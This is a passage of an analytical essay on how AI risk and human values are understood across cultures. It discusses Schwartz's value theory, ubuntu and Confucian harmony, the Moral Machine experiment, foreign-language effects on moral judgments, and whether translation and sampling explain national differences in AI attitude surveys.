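Scientists from both countries have nevertheless signed a statement that uses the English terms. The 2024 statement, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin). The word "even" shows that existential risks are meant to be worse than catastrophic ones, which fits every definition above. The signatories could still disagree about how to classify the blackout, but they would probably not need to resolve that before trying to prevent it.

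### Whether defining risk is a form of power

Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua CISS, thinks the competition over these definitions is political. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) notes that experts from many countries agree at conferences that AI might threaten human survival, but their countries then go back to competing. Dong asks why, if the threat is so grave, it doesn't unite them.

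She answers that defining AI risk has become a way to compete. Governments normally identify a danger before designing rules for it, but with AI, she argues, they choose the governance that suits them and then describe the danger to match. American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics and trustworthy AI builds on its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies similarly promote the safety methods they are best at. A government or company gains power by getting everyone else to accept its definition of the risk as the scientific consensus.

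Dong contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose blast and fallout people can measure. Blast and fallout determine how severe a nuclear war would be, and severity does seem harder to measure for AI, since people can't agree on which disaster to measure. But the European definition of risk also includes probability, and there is no agreed probability for nuclear war either. A Chinese reply published by Tsinghua CISS quotes an American author, Sisson, who finds "no widely accepted analytical means" of estimating how likely any AI-powered military crisis is.

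Her examples mostly concern which dangers deserve attention first, and people who share a concept of risk can disagree about that. Two doctors may share a concept of disease even if one campaigns against smoking and the other against malaria. If officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing stopped using the word "risk" and instead discussed how likely mass unemployment is and how bad it would be, they would probably still disagree. Their disagreement would be about facts or priorities, so a common definition would not resolve it.

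The national positions also overlap more than Dong's account suggests. China's framework discusses an AI system that competes with humanity for control, and the European taxonomy includes loss of control. Wasil and Durgin found experts in both China and the United States who worry about AI escaping human control. But they searched specifically for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common the worry is in either country.

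Face-to-face discussions provide better evidence. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes four rounds of talks between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. According to the Chinese version, the experts differed over some priorities but consistently agreed that the security risks of AI are urgent. They also discussed specific weaknesses, such as biased algorithms and poisoned training data, so their agreement was about more than a word. Dong's colleague Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, sees China and the United States beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety.

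Dong might not object to any of this. She says real dangers remain however people define them, and she wants countries to try different forms of governance without waiting for a single framework. Her claim about power is strongest where a definition has legal or practical consequences. For example, the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list if they are at least as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights as those already on it. If the Commission adds a company's product, the company takes on new duties, even if everyone involved means the same thing by "risk".

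## Human values: what is shared and what varies between cultures

How bad a harm is depends partly on what people value. Suppose a woman in Durban inherits her grandmother's house. She wants to sell it and open a restaurant in Cape Town, but she promised her grandmother that her cousins could always live there. An estate agent tells her the house would fetch two million rand.

Suppose a woman wants to sell a house worth two million rand but believes she should keep her promise not to sell it. English speakers could use the word "value" for each of these facts. Her wish to sell is a preference, her belief that she should keep the promise is a moral principle, and the two million rand is the house's economic worth. She may want to sell and still think it would be wrong, and neither attitude changes the price.

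Smart and colleagues borrow a similar division from the anthropologist David Graeber, who distinguishes three senses of "value". The first is an idea of what is good or proper in life, and the second is how much people would give up to get something. The third comes from linguistics and is the meaning a word gets from its differences from other words, such as the difference between "snow" and "ice".

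Economists often infer preferences from choices. If the woman sells, an observer might conclude that she cares more about money than about her promise, though she may have sold to pay for a cousin's operation. Smart and colleagues argue that most alignment research has inherited this approach. Typically, people choose between two answers from a model, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people chose. Smart and colleagues classify 87% of the papers they read as maximising utility in this way.

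### *Jiazhi* and *jiazhiguan*

Chinese speakers use *jiazhi* (价值) for value in general, including what a house is worth. The word appears in economic terms such as 商业价值 (commercial value) and Marx's 剩余价值 (surplus value), but also in 价值判断 (value judgement). *Jiazhiguan* (价值观) adds a character meaning "view" and refers to a person's idea of what matters.

English speakers make roughly the same distinction with a plural, saying that the house has value and the woman has values. But English usually drops the plural when one noun modifies another, so people say "value alignment", just as they say "shoe shop". The usual Chinese term, 价值对齐, also uses the shorter word, 价值. Because of the office sense of *duiqi*, a manager who hears 价值对齐 without context might think it means agreeing on what a product is worth to customers.

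The shorter word also makes it easier to forget that values belong to someone. A *jiazhiguan* is always somebody's view, which leads readers to ask whose, while *jiazhi* can sound like a property of the thing being valued. Some Chinese writers avoid this by using the longer word in the term itself, 价值观对齐 (*jiazhiguan duiqi*). The two terms probably differ only in connotation, because definitions of value alignment, such as Sun and Wang's, tend to use the longer word anyway.

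### Ten values in a circle

The most widely tested list of human values comes from the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that guide people's lives across many situations and vary in importance. By this definition, wanting success is a value, but wanting to sell a particular house is not. He derives ten values from people's biological needs, what they need to deal with one another, and what groups need to survive.

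*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports how values rank in importance, on average, across 13 national or regional samples roughly representative of adults or workers.

| Value | What people who hold it aim for | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | the welfare of people close to them | 1 |
| Self-direction | thinking and acting independently | joint 2 |
| Universalism | tolerance, and the welfare of everyone and of nature | joint 2 |
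| Security | safety and stability, for themselves and society | 4 |
| Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking social norms | 5 |
| Achievement | success by the standards of their society | 6 |
| Hedonism | pleasure | 7 |
| Stimulation | novelty and excitement | 8 |
| Tradition | respect for custom and religion | 9 |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources | 10 |

Schwartz's main claim is that these values form a circle, in which neighbouring values have similar motives and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Power and achievement lie opposite universalism and benevolence, because pursuing one's own success often gets in the way of helping others. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. If the woman sells the house to open her restaurant, she puts achievement ahead of benevolence, and probably ahead of tradition too.

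To test this, researchers ask people to rate several dozen specific values, such as honesty or wealth, as guiding principles in their lives. Software then plots the values on a plane, placing those with similar rating patterns close together. If the theory is right, the circle appears even though the software is not programmed to produce it. Schwartz reports evidence for the circle from 67 nations.

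The circle shows only which values go together, so two countries can share it and still have very different priorities. Schwartz and Bardi found that priorities were also similar across nations. They added about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 students in 54, which brought the total to 63 nations. When they correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the others, the mean correlation was at least 0.90 in all three sets. Groups still differed despite these high correlations, with teachers caring more than students about security and tradition, and less about pleasure.

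The main exceptions were in Africa. Student samples from six African nations had a mean correlation of only 0.73 with the worldwide average, but 0.94 with one another. All the black African samples put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. In six samples from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the two broad oppositions appeared, but several of the ten values were not clearly distinct from one another.

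The questionnaire may have caused some of the blurring, because rating abstract nouns on a nine-point scale is an odd task. In Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001), *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, respondents instead compared themselves with short descriptions of people. The structure of their values was close to the theory's among 3,210 South Africans and among 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14.

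Schwartz later split the ten values into 19. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) tested these on 53,472 people in 32 language versions. Across the groups, the values fell around the circle in exactly the predicted order.

Schwartz's theory fit less closely in a study of China alone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, surveyed 9,590 people and found the same two oppositions. The theory treats being dependable and caring for others as neighbouring parts of benevolence, but in the Chinese data they lay on opposite sides of the circle, with dependability closer to success and social order. Wang and colleagues suggest that Chinese people see trustworthiness partly as a condition of success and partly as doing one's duty. If so, the concept itself is slightly different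 in China, though the three questions about dependability didn't measure it very reliably.

The Chinese respondents ranked the security of society first, while benevolence usually comes first elsewhere. In an earlier Chinese study, following rules came first and the security of society fourth, and the newer sample had an average age under 21, so neither study reliably shows what Chinese people as a whole value most. Comparing average scores between countries also requires a strict form of measurement invariance, which earlier studies of a European version of the questionnaire failed to find, according to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*.

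Schwartz's circle of ten value types is still the best evidence that people in different cultures share many value concepts but weigh them differently. Respondents could rate only the values on the list they were given, so Schwartz let researchers in 18 countries add up to six values they thought were missing. The added values grouped with the existing ten types and did not suggest an eleventh.

### The Moral Machine

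People who share a value can still disagree about what to do when it conflicts with another. In 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put such conflicts into an online game called the Moral Machine. Each session had 13 scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the player decides whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The researchers varied nine features, including how many people were in each group, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally.

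Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). The site was available in ten languages and had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected who was spared. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character was 49 percentage points more likely to survive than an old one.

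Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by how similar their answers were. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster, mainly Latin America and places with French influence, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women.

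These differences are mostly in how strongly people hold a preference. People in the Eastern cluster still tended to save the young, which fits fairly well with the idea that cultures share values but weigh them differently. The visitors were volunteers with internet access, and disproportionately young, male and educated, so their answers don't show what whole countries think.

Players of the Moral Machine also couldn't refuse to rank people. Someone who thinks all lives count equally still had to choose which group to save, and over millions of decisions even a slight preference would look like a moral principle. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed in 2020 that when respondents could choose to have a self-driving car ignore age, sex and status, most did.

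### The same dilemma in a second language

Many visitors to the Moral Machine must have answered in a language other than their first, since the site offered only ten. This could have affected their judgments, because people sometimes respond to a dilemma differently in a foreign language.

The standard experiments use two older dilemmas about a runaway tram that will kill five people. In the switch dilemma, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. In a later study, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about both dilemmas. On average, 81% approved of diverting the tram and 51% approved of pushing the man. Approval rates varied widely between countries, but in every country more people approved of diverting the tram than of pushing the man.

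In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Albert Costa and colleagues (2014) gave both dilemmas to 725 people, who were either Spanish speakers who had learned English or English speakers who had learned Spanish. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read the dilemmas in their native or foreign language.

| | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Would divert the tram | 81% | 80% |
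| Would push the man | 18% | 44% |

Both columns cover people from the same cultures, so culture can't explain the gap. The Spanish or English wording can't explain it either, because each language was native for some participants and foreign for others. Costa and colleagues suggest that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone. This would also explain why the switch dilemma, which is less upsetting, produced no difference. In 2017, Sayuri Hayakawa and colleagues found that people using a foreign language seemed less concerned about breaking the rule against harming others, but no more concerned about saving the greater number.

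Later meta-analyses by Circi and colleagues (2021) and Stankovic and colleagues (2022) both found a small average effect, much smaller than the 26 points in the table. In 2018, Franziska Čavar and Agnieszka Tytus found no effect among Croatian speakers who were fluent in German and at home in German culture. The effect may therefore depend on how foreign the language feels.

If Nigerians answering in English in Lagos seem more willing to sacrifice one person for five than Germans answering in German in Berlin, some of the Nigerians might have answered differently in Yoruba. The cleanest way to separate the effect of language from that of culture is to randomly assign bilinguals from the same place to one language or the other, as Costa did.

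### Ubuntu and harmony

Some moral ideas don't have a one-word equivalent in English. *Ubuntu*, in Zulu, Xhosa and related languages, comes from the root for "person" and means something like "humanness". People usually explain it with the proverb *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". In *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999), Archbishop Desmond Tutu wrote that the word is very hard to translate into a Western language. Saying that someone has ubuntu is high praise. It means that they are generous, hospitable and caring, and see their own humanity as bound up with other people's.

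The philosopher Thaddeus Metz tried to turn the idea into a precise theory in *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007). In the version he favours, an action is right to the extent that it promotes harmony between people and reduces discord. Harmony requires people to care about one another's welfare and to identify with one another, which means thinking of themselves as "we" and pursuing common aims. Two neighbours who send money to each other's charities but never speak have goodwill but no shared identity.

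Suppose the woman in Durban calls a family meeting about the house, six of her ten relatives vote to sell, and everyone gets a fair share of the money. Metz thinks many Africans would object to deciding by majority when people could have kept talking until they agreed. Someone who judges fairness by votes and shares may see nothing wrong with the decision.

African philosophers disagree about how much the idea makes personhood depend on the community. Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that people become persons gradually, by taking part in a community, and can fail at it. Kwame Gyekye replied that this view gives the community too much power, since people have rights and can judge their community's customs. When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, several judges appealed to ubuntu, partly to argue against vengeance.

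Ubuntu would probably count as benevolence on Schwartz's list, along with some universalism and conformity. This may help explain the African samples. The questions about conformity asked about politeness, obedience and honouring one's parents. Someone who thinks relationships make people who they are might rate all of these highly and so score high on conformity, a word that suggests submission more than "ubuntu" does. Schwartz and Bardi didn't test this explanation.

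The Confucian idea of harmony, *he* (和), has the opposite problem, because it seems to have a good English equivalent. In English, "harmony" can mean only that nobody is quarrelling. In the *Zuozhuan*, an ancient Chinese chronicle, a duke praises a minister for being in harmony with him, and his adviser Yan Ying replies that the minister merely agrees with him. Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup in which the cook balances fish with vinegar, salt and plums, and compares a minister who repeats the duke's opinions to a cook who seasons water with more water.

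The *Analects* of Confucius makes the same contrast between *he* and *tong* (同, "sameness"), and says that the gentleman seeks *he* and the petty man seeks *tong*. The philosopher Chenyang Li argues in *The Confucian Ideal of Harmony* (2006) that *he* requires differences and often tension between them. Someone who values harmony in this sense may have a duty to contradict the ruler.

Chinese speakers don't always use the word this way, though. *Hexie* (和谐), the modern word for "harmony", is one of the twelve core socialist values. After the government adopted "harmonious society" as a slogan in the 2000s, internet users began to joke that censors had "harmonised" their deleted posts. Yan Ying would have called such censorship *tong*, or sameness. A developer who wanted an AI system to promote *hexie* would therefore have to choose between very different meanings, even when working only in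 Chinese.

English speakers can understand ubuntu and *he* after a few paragraphs of explanation, but those explanations had to describe a family meeting and a soup. The cultures differ in which considerations people group together and why, which is a deeper difference than how much weight people give each consideration.

### What a list of values leaves out

Anthropologists have recently made this point in criticising AI researchers. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) objects to the assumptions that researchers can infer and quantify values from behaviour, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that values are suitable targets for a machine to maximise.

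She relies on a distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description of a wink is that an eyelid closed. A thick one includes whether it was a twitch, a signal to a friend or a parody of somebody else's wink. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz applied this to cockfights in Bali, where men sometimes bet much of a year's income at even odds on a plainly outmatched bird. An observer who saw only the bets would think the men were bad at gambling. Geertz learned that they were showing loyalty and protecting their standing.

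Timing can also affect what an exchange means. If a neighbour brings you a cake and you immediately pay her for the ingredients, you have turned a gift into a purchase. Schmer-Galunder takes this from Marcel Mauss's work on gift exchange, where the delay before giving something back is part of what makes it a gift. She also points out that in many cultures a place carries memories and obligations, so no other place can substitute for it. Even if the cousins could buy a better house with the two million rand, it would not replace their grandmother's.

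Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, make the related complaint that many tests of whether language models fit a culture treat culture as a checklist, with items such as "Singaporeans value being on time" or a question about where to find a landmark. A model could get 90% of the items right and still speak too casually to somebody's grandmother. The paper recommends choosing a narrow setting, deciding in advance what a good answer would be in that setting, and having people from it judge the model's replies.

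The objection is strongest against inferring values from behaviour and then maximising them. The woman may have sold the house out of greed or devotion, and more data on house sales wouldn't show which. The objection is weaker against Schwartz, who asks people what matters to them and doesn't propose that anyone maximise the answers. Mauss's account of gifts generalises across very different societies, so anthropologists also need concepts that apply in more than one place.

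Thick description has practical problems as well. Schmer-Galunder accepts that fieldwork, which takes one to three years, is impractical for AI developers. People also find it hard to agree on what counts as thick. When Smart and colleagues classified papers as giving thin or thick accounts of values, pairs of annotators agreed only 53% of the time.

A list of values can correct mistakes that a vivid story might encourage. Among Chinese respondents in Wang and colleagues' survey, the freedom to choose one's own actions came fifth of the 19 values and tradition came sixteenth. Someone who has read about Confucian duty might have expected them to care a great deal about tradition and little about independence. Lists can also show researchers where to look more closely. They showed that the African samples differed from the rest, although it would probably take fieldwork to learn what the respondents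 meant by their answers.

In Durban, a questionnaire might show that the woman and her cousins all care about family and independence, and that the cousins rank family higher. That would be useful to know before the meeting, but somebody would still have to ask the cousins why they won't accept a better house down the road.

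## What comparative surveys of attitudes to AI show, and whether their questions mean the same everywhere

Surveys of attitudes to AI cover dozens of countries and have to be translated, so their results depend on the translations as well as on what people think.

### Four surveys and their questions

The polling company Ipsos runs a yearly survey called the AI Monitor. In March and April 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries, mostly online, how far they agreed or disagreed with a series of statements. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, gives the English wording of one statement as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Another replaces "nervous" with "excited".

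*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Between January and June 2025, Pew questioned nationally representative samples, including 28,333 adults outside the United States. Interviewers telephoned people in most of the rich countries and met them face to face in most of the others. The questionnaire explained that AI is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much people had heard about it. It then asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It also asked how much they trusted their own country, the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI effectively.

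*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The study surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries and measured whether they were willing to trust AI systems, for example by relying on their output or giving them information. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson, June 2026) reports a poll by the British firm Public First, which polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about whether AI would make society better or worse.

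The table gives percentages for 13 of the 22 countries that both Ipsos and Pew covered.

| | Excited (Ipsos) | Nervous (Ipsos) | More excited than concerned (Pew) | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 | 64 | 10 | 50 | 44 |
| Canada | 26 | 67 | 9 | 45 | 64 |
| Britain | 29 | 62 | 13 | 39 | 57 |
| Australia | 36 | 67 | 13 | 49 | 65 |
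| Germany | 37 | 41 | 17 | 29 | 70 |
| Italy | 47 | 45 | 12 | 50 | 37 |
| Israel | 39 | 30 | 29 | 21 | 72 |
| Japan | 47 | 31 | 16 | 28 | 41 |
| South Korea | 74 | 40 | 22 | 16 | 55 |
| Brazil | 52 | 41 | 10 | 48 | 36 |
| South Africa | 68 | 53 | 18 | 30 | 64 |
| Indonesia | 76 | 43 | 14 | 32 | 74 |
| India | 79 | 63 | 16 | 19 | 89 |

Journalists usually conclude from surveys like these that people in emerging economies, especially in Asia, are more hopeful about AI than people in rich countries. In the Melbourne study, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Public First found the most hope in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Journalists also usually conclude that English-speaking countries are especially worried. Six of the seven most nervous countries in the Ipsos survey are mainly English-speaking, and the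 seventh is India.

The first pattern almost disappears in the Pew survey. Of the 22 countries covered by both Ipsos and Pew, seven are middle-income (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey). In the Ipsos survey, the share of people who were excited has a simple average of 64% across these seven countries, compared with 40% across the 15 richer ones. In the Pew survey, the share who were more excited than concerned averages 15% in the middle-income group and 16% in the richer one. Brazilians are among the most hopeful in Public First's poll and among the most concerned in Pew's.

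The second pattern has more support. The United States, Australia and Canada also rank near the top of Pew's list for concern, although so do Italy, Brazil and Greece.

### How a translation can create a national difference

Psychologists often describe an answer to a survey question with a simple equation:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude is what the question is meant to measure, such as how nervous someone is about AI. The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the average answer of people whose attitude is zero, and the error covers everything else, such as a bad mood or a misread word. If the loading and intercept are the same in every country, the question has measurement invariance, and people with the same attitude give the same average answer whichever country they live in.

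In two imaginary countries, Northland and Southland, people feel exactly the same about AI. A pollster asks people in both whether AI makes them nervous, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Northland's translator picks a word for "nervous" that suggests panic, while Southland's picks one that suggests slight unease. People admit to unease more readily, so the intercept is 3.0 in Southland and 2.5 in Northland. If the average attitude is zero and the loading is 1 in both countries, the average answer is 2.5 + 1 × 0 = 2.5 in Northland and 3.0 + 1 × 0 = 3.0 in Southland.

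A half-point difference in average answers can produce a large gap in the share of people who agree, which is the figure newspapers report. If each country's answers follow a bell curve around its average with a standard deviation of one point, and everyone above 2.5 counts as agreeing, then 50% of Northlanders and 69% of Southlanders would be counted as nervous, a gap of 19 percentage points between two countries with identical attitudes.

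That is larger than some of the gaps that surveys have found. In the Ipsos survey, nervousness averages 65% in the six mainly English-speaking countries and 49% in the six Spanish-speaking ones. Under the same assumptions, a shift of about 0.4 points would produce that difference.

There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the words are awkward to translate. The Spanish edition of the Ipsos report uses *emocionado* for "excited" in one chart and *me entusiasman* ("they make me enthusiastic") in others, though the questionnaire may well have used only one of them. *Emocionado* can also describe someone moved to tears. In German, *aufgeregt* can mean either excited or nervous, so a translator would do well to avoid it.

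The Ipsos figures for nervousness also cluster by language. They run from 62% to 67% in the six English-speaking countries and from 44% to 52% in the six Spanish-speaking ones, even though the Spanish-speaking group includes countries as different as Spain and Peru. Excitement varies much more within each language. Among the Spanish-speaking countries, it runs from 43% in Argentina to 65% in Peru. The clustering in nervousness could arise because the English word is milder than the Spanish one, or because English speakers read one another's newspapers.

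### Three degrees of invariance

Researchers can't separate the intercept from the attitude with a single question. Southland's average of 3.0 could come from a mild word or from people who really are half a point more nervous. Researchers therefore ask several questions about the same attitude and test how the answers relate to each other.

| Degree | What must be the same in each country | What researchers can then compare |
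|---|---|---|
| Configural | which questions go together | whether the attitude has the same broad structure |
| Metric | also the loadings | relationships, such as how strongly nervousness rises with age |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | national averages |

If Southlanders score higher on just one of five questions about nervousness, the likely cause is that question's translation. If they score higher on all five, they may really be more nervous, but the test can't distinguish this from five translations that are all slightly too mild.

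In *Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues tested a scale of this kind for AI. They gave five short statements, in German, Chinese and English, to 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the UK. The statements fell into the same two groups in each sample, one about accepting AI and one about fearing it. This is some evidence of configural invariance, though the UK sample is very small for such a test. It isn't enough to show that Germans fear AI more than Chinese people do. That comparison would require scalar invariance, which the European version of Schwartz's values questionnaire failed to reach.

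The headline figures from Ipsos and Pew come from single questions, so nobody can run these tests on them. The next best thing is to check whether particular sources of error could produce the national differences.

### People who agree with everything

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit known as acquiescence. In India, 79% of respondents told Ipsos that AI excites them and 63% that it makes them nervous. These add up to 142%, so at least 42% must have agreed with both. In Thailand, at least 38% did. Ipsos interprets this as mixed feelings, which is quite plausible, since people can also be both excited and nervous about a new job. But someone who agrees with every statement would give the same answers.

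Subtracting the percentage who say they are nervous from the percentage who say they are excited partly corrects for people who agree with any statement. Suppose a fifth of a country does this, and among everyone else 60% are excited and 40% are nervous. The survey will find 68% excited and 52% nervous. Both numbers are too high, but the difference of 16 points has the right sign and is close to the true difference of 20 points among the people who answered carefully.

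Subtracting the percentage of respondents who are nervous about AI from the percentage who are excited changes how some countries compare. The difference is 16 points in Japan, India and Thailand, although Japan seems lukewarm next to the other two when only excitement is counted. In Japan, 47% of respondents are excited and 31% are nervous.

Acquiescence doesn't explain why Ipsos finds so much more excitement in middle-income countries, though. If people there just agreed more, they should also report more nervousness, but average nervousness is 49% in both groups of countries. When nervousness is subtracted from excitement, the middle-income group is still about 24 points more positive than the richer one.

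Other people prefer the ends of a scale. In the Pew survey, 71% of Indians had "a lot" of trust in their country to regulate AI, and only 19% had "some". When asked about China as a regulator, 41% of Indians chose "no trust at all" and only 10% chose "not too much". Germans' answers were more evenly spread, with 22% having a lot of trust in their own country and 48% having some. The gap between India and Germany is 49 points if only the top answers are compared, but 19 if the two positive answers are combined. Pollsters usually report the combined figure, which removes most of this problem.

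### Who answers, and what they have heard

Sampling seems a better explanation for the disagreement between Ipsos and Pew. People who join an online panel in Jakarta probably use the internet more than most Indonesians, and perhaps have more education. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly tend to be more excited about AI. In Greece, 20% of them were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of people who used the internet less. Online panels should therefore make people in most countries look more excited about AI than they are, and the error should be largest where many people are rarely online.

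Answers to questions about knowledge of AI show how different the samples must be. In the Ipsos survey, 89% of Indonesian respondents agreed that they had a good understanding of what AI is, the highest share of any country surveyed. A year earlier, 43% of Indonesian respondents told Pew's interviewers they had heard or read nothing at all about it.

Japan comes last of the 32 countries in the Ipsos survey, with 48% claiming a good understanding of AI, but first of the 25 in the Pew survey, with 53% having heard a lot about it. Sampling is unlikely to explain the difference, since most Japanese people are online. Modesty might, because claiming a good understanding is more like self-praise than saying you have heard a lot. If so, the Ipsos question partly measures how willing people are to claim expertise.

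Across the Pew countries, awareness of AI rises with income per head (correlation 0.81). In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about AI. If someone who has heard nothing about AI says it excites them, they may be reacting to the interviewer's sentence about speech and pictures. Others decline to answer, as 26% of Indians did when Pew asked whether they were excited or concerned. Percentages of all Indians therefore understate both excitement and concern compared with percentages from a country like Australia, where almost everyone answered.

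The Melbourne study's sampling also casts doubt on its results. According to Stanford HAI, the study's Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The study found that people in emerging economies use AI more than people in advanced ones, but in data on whole populations, AI use rises with income per head.

Gillespie and colleagues reply that the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education. This helps, but it compares young Nigerian graduates with young Canadian graduates who are also on online panels. It can't correct for how panel members differ from other graduates of the same age, and it provides little information about Nigerians who never go online.

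Pew may have skewed comparisons between countries by interviewing people face to face in all nine middle-income countries but in only one rich one, Israel. People may be more polite about new technology in person, but that should make the middle-income countries look more enthusiastic, which isn't what Pew found. Pew's question also differed from those in the online surveys because it let people say they were equally excited and concerned. Sampling is still the most likely reason that hope in emerging economies looks so much greater in the online surveys. If so, the usual headline that these countries are more hopeful about AI mostly describes people there who are already comfortable with technology.

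### English-speaking countries and the English language

The worry in English-speaking countries needs a different explanation, because it shows up in random samples as well as online panels. The best evidence comes from an August 2025 YouGov poll of four English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) and five Western European ones (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). All nine are fairly rich and have high internet use, so differences in income and sampling matter less.

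In the four English-speaking countries, 25–28% of people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, and 31–36% expected more drawbacks. In the other five countries, only 14–27% expected more drawbacks. Spaniards were the most positive, with 49% expecting more benefits.

If one badly translated word caused this pattern, the pattern should appear only in questions that use that word. YouGov asked about AI's effect on 17 areas of life, from healthcare to dating, and English speakers were generally more negative throughout. They also tended to be more pessimistic about whether AI would destroy more jobs than it creates, a question that can be asked without a word for an emotion. In Britain and Australia, 66% expected a net loss of jobs, the highest share in the poll.

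Two questions about worry help test whether the word means the same across languages. Between 16% and 27% of people with jobs, depending on the country, were worried about AI's effect on their current job, and the English-speaking countries were spread through the ranking. But 33–36% of people in the English-speaking countries were worried about its effect on their future careers, compared with 21–28% in the others. If "worried" were a milder word in English than in the other languages, English speakers should have seemed more worried on both questions.

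So the difference is probably at least largely one of opinion. The topics that divide the countries most also look like local disagreements. On job security, Britain's net score (positive answers minus negative ones) is −56 and Spain's is +10. On transport, Germany scores +43 and the other eight countries score between +8 and +26, so Germany can differ from its neighbours about as much as English speakers do.

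Attitudes to AI vary between countries that share a language, so English doesn't by itself make people gloomy about AI. Ireland and Britain can use the same English questionnaire, but 43% of Irish respondents told Ipsos they were excited about AI, compared with 29% of British respondents. In Singapore, where schools teach mainly in English, the figure was 61%.

Belgium allows a rougher check on French and Dutch, since most Belgians speak one or the other. Nervousness was 49% in France, 47% in the Netherlands and 46% in Belgium, and excitement was between 33% and 36% in all three. If the French and Dutch words differed seriously in meaning, the results for France and the Netherlands would probably have differed more, unless a real difference in attitudes cancelled out the effect.

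The ideal check would compare people in one country who answer in different languages. Canada could provide this comparison, but the published YouGov and Ipsos results give only a single national figure. Pew interviews Americans in English or Spanish but also reports their answers together. Even separate figures would mix the effects of language and culture, unless pollsters randomly assigned bilingual people to a language, as Costa did.

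Research on other topics suggests that the language of a survey about AI would have some effect on the answers. In 2006, Anne-Wil Harzing compared students' responses to questionnaires in 26 countries and found that they gave more middling answers in English than in their native language. This finding is about people who speak English as a foreign language, so the language effect could be much larger in an English survey in India or Nigeria than in one in Australia.

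### Income, familiarity and trust in government

If the national differences are partly real, people may have good reasons for their attitudes. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers more to people in emerging economies, where it could speed up economic progress. A free chatbot that can explain tax law is worth more to a shopkeeper who has never been able to afford an accountant than to one who has. The Pew results don't fit this very well, because the only two countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned were Israel and South Korea, both rich.

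Familiarity with AI could make people fear it more, if they have seen it replace a colleague, or less, if they have used it to do their homework. Within many of the countries in the Pew survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of them were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. This pattern doesn't seem to hold between countries, since people in rich countries have heard the most about AI but are no more excited on average than people in middle-income ones.

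Trust in government is another possible explanation. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their country to regulate it. Only 22% of Greeks trust their country to do so, the lowest share in the survey, and nearly half of Greeks are mainly concerned. But 65% of Australians and 64% of Canadians trust their countries to regulate AI, and both populations are among the most worried surveyed. Enthusiasm could also lead to trust, since someone who sees little danger in AI doesn't need much from a regulator.

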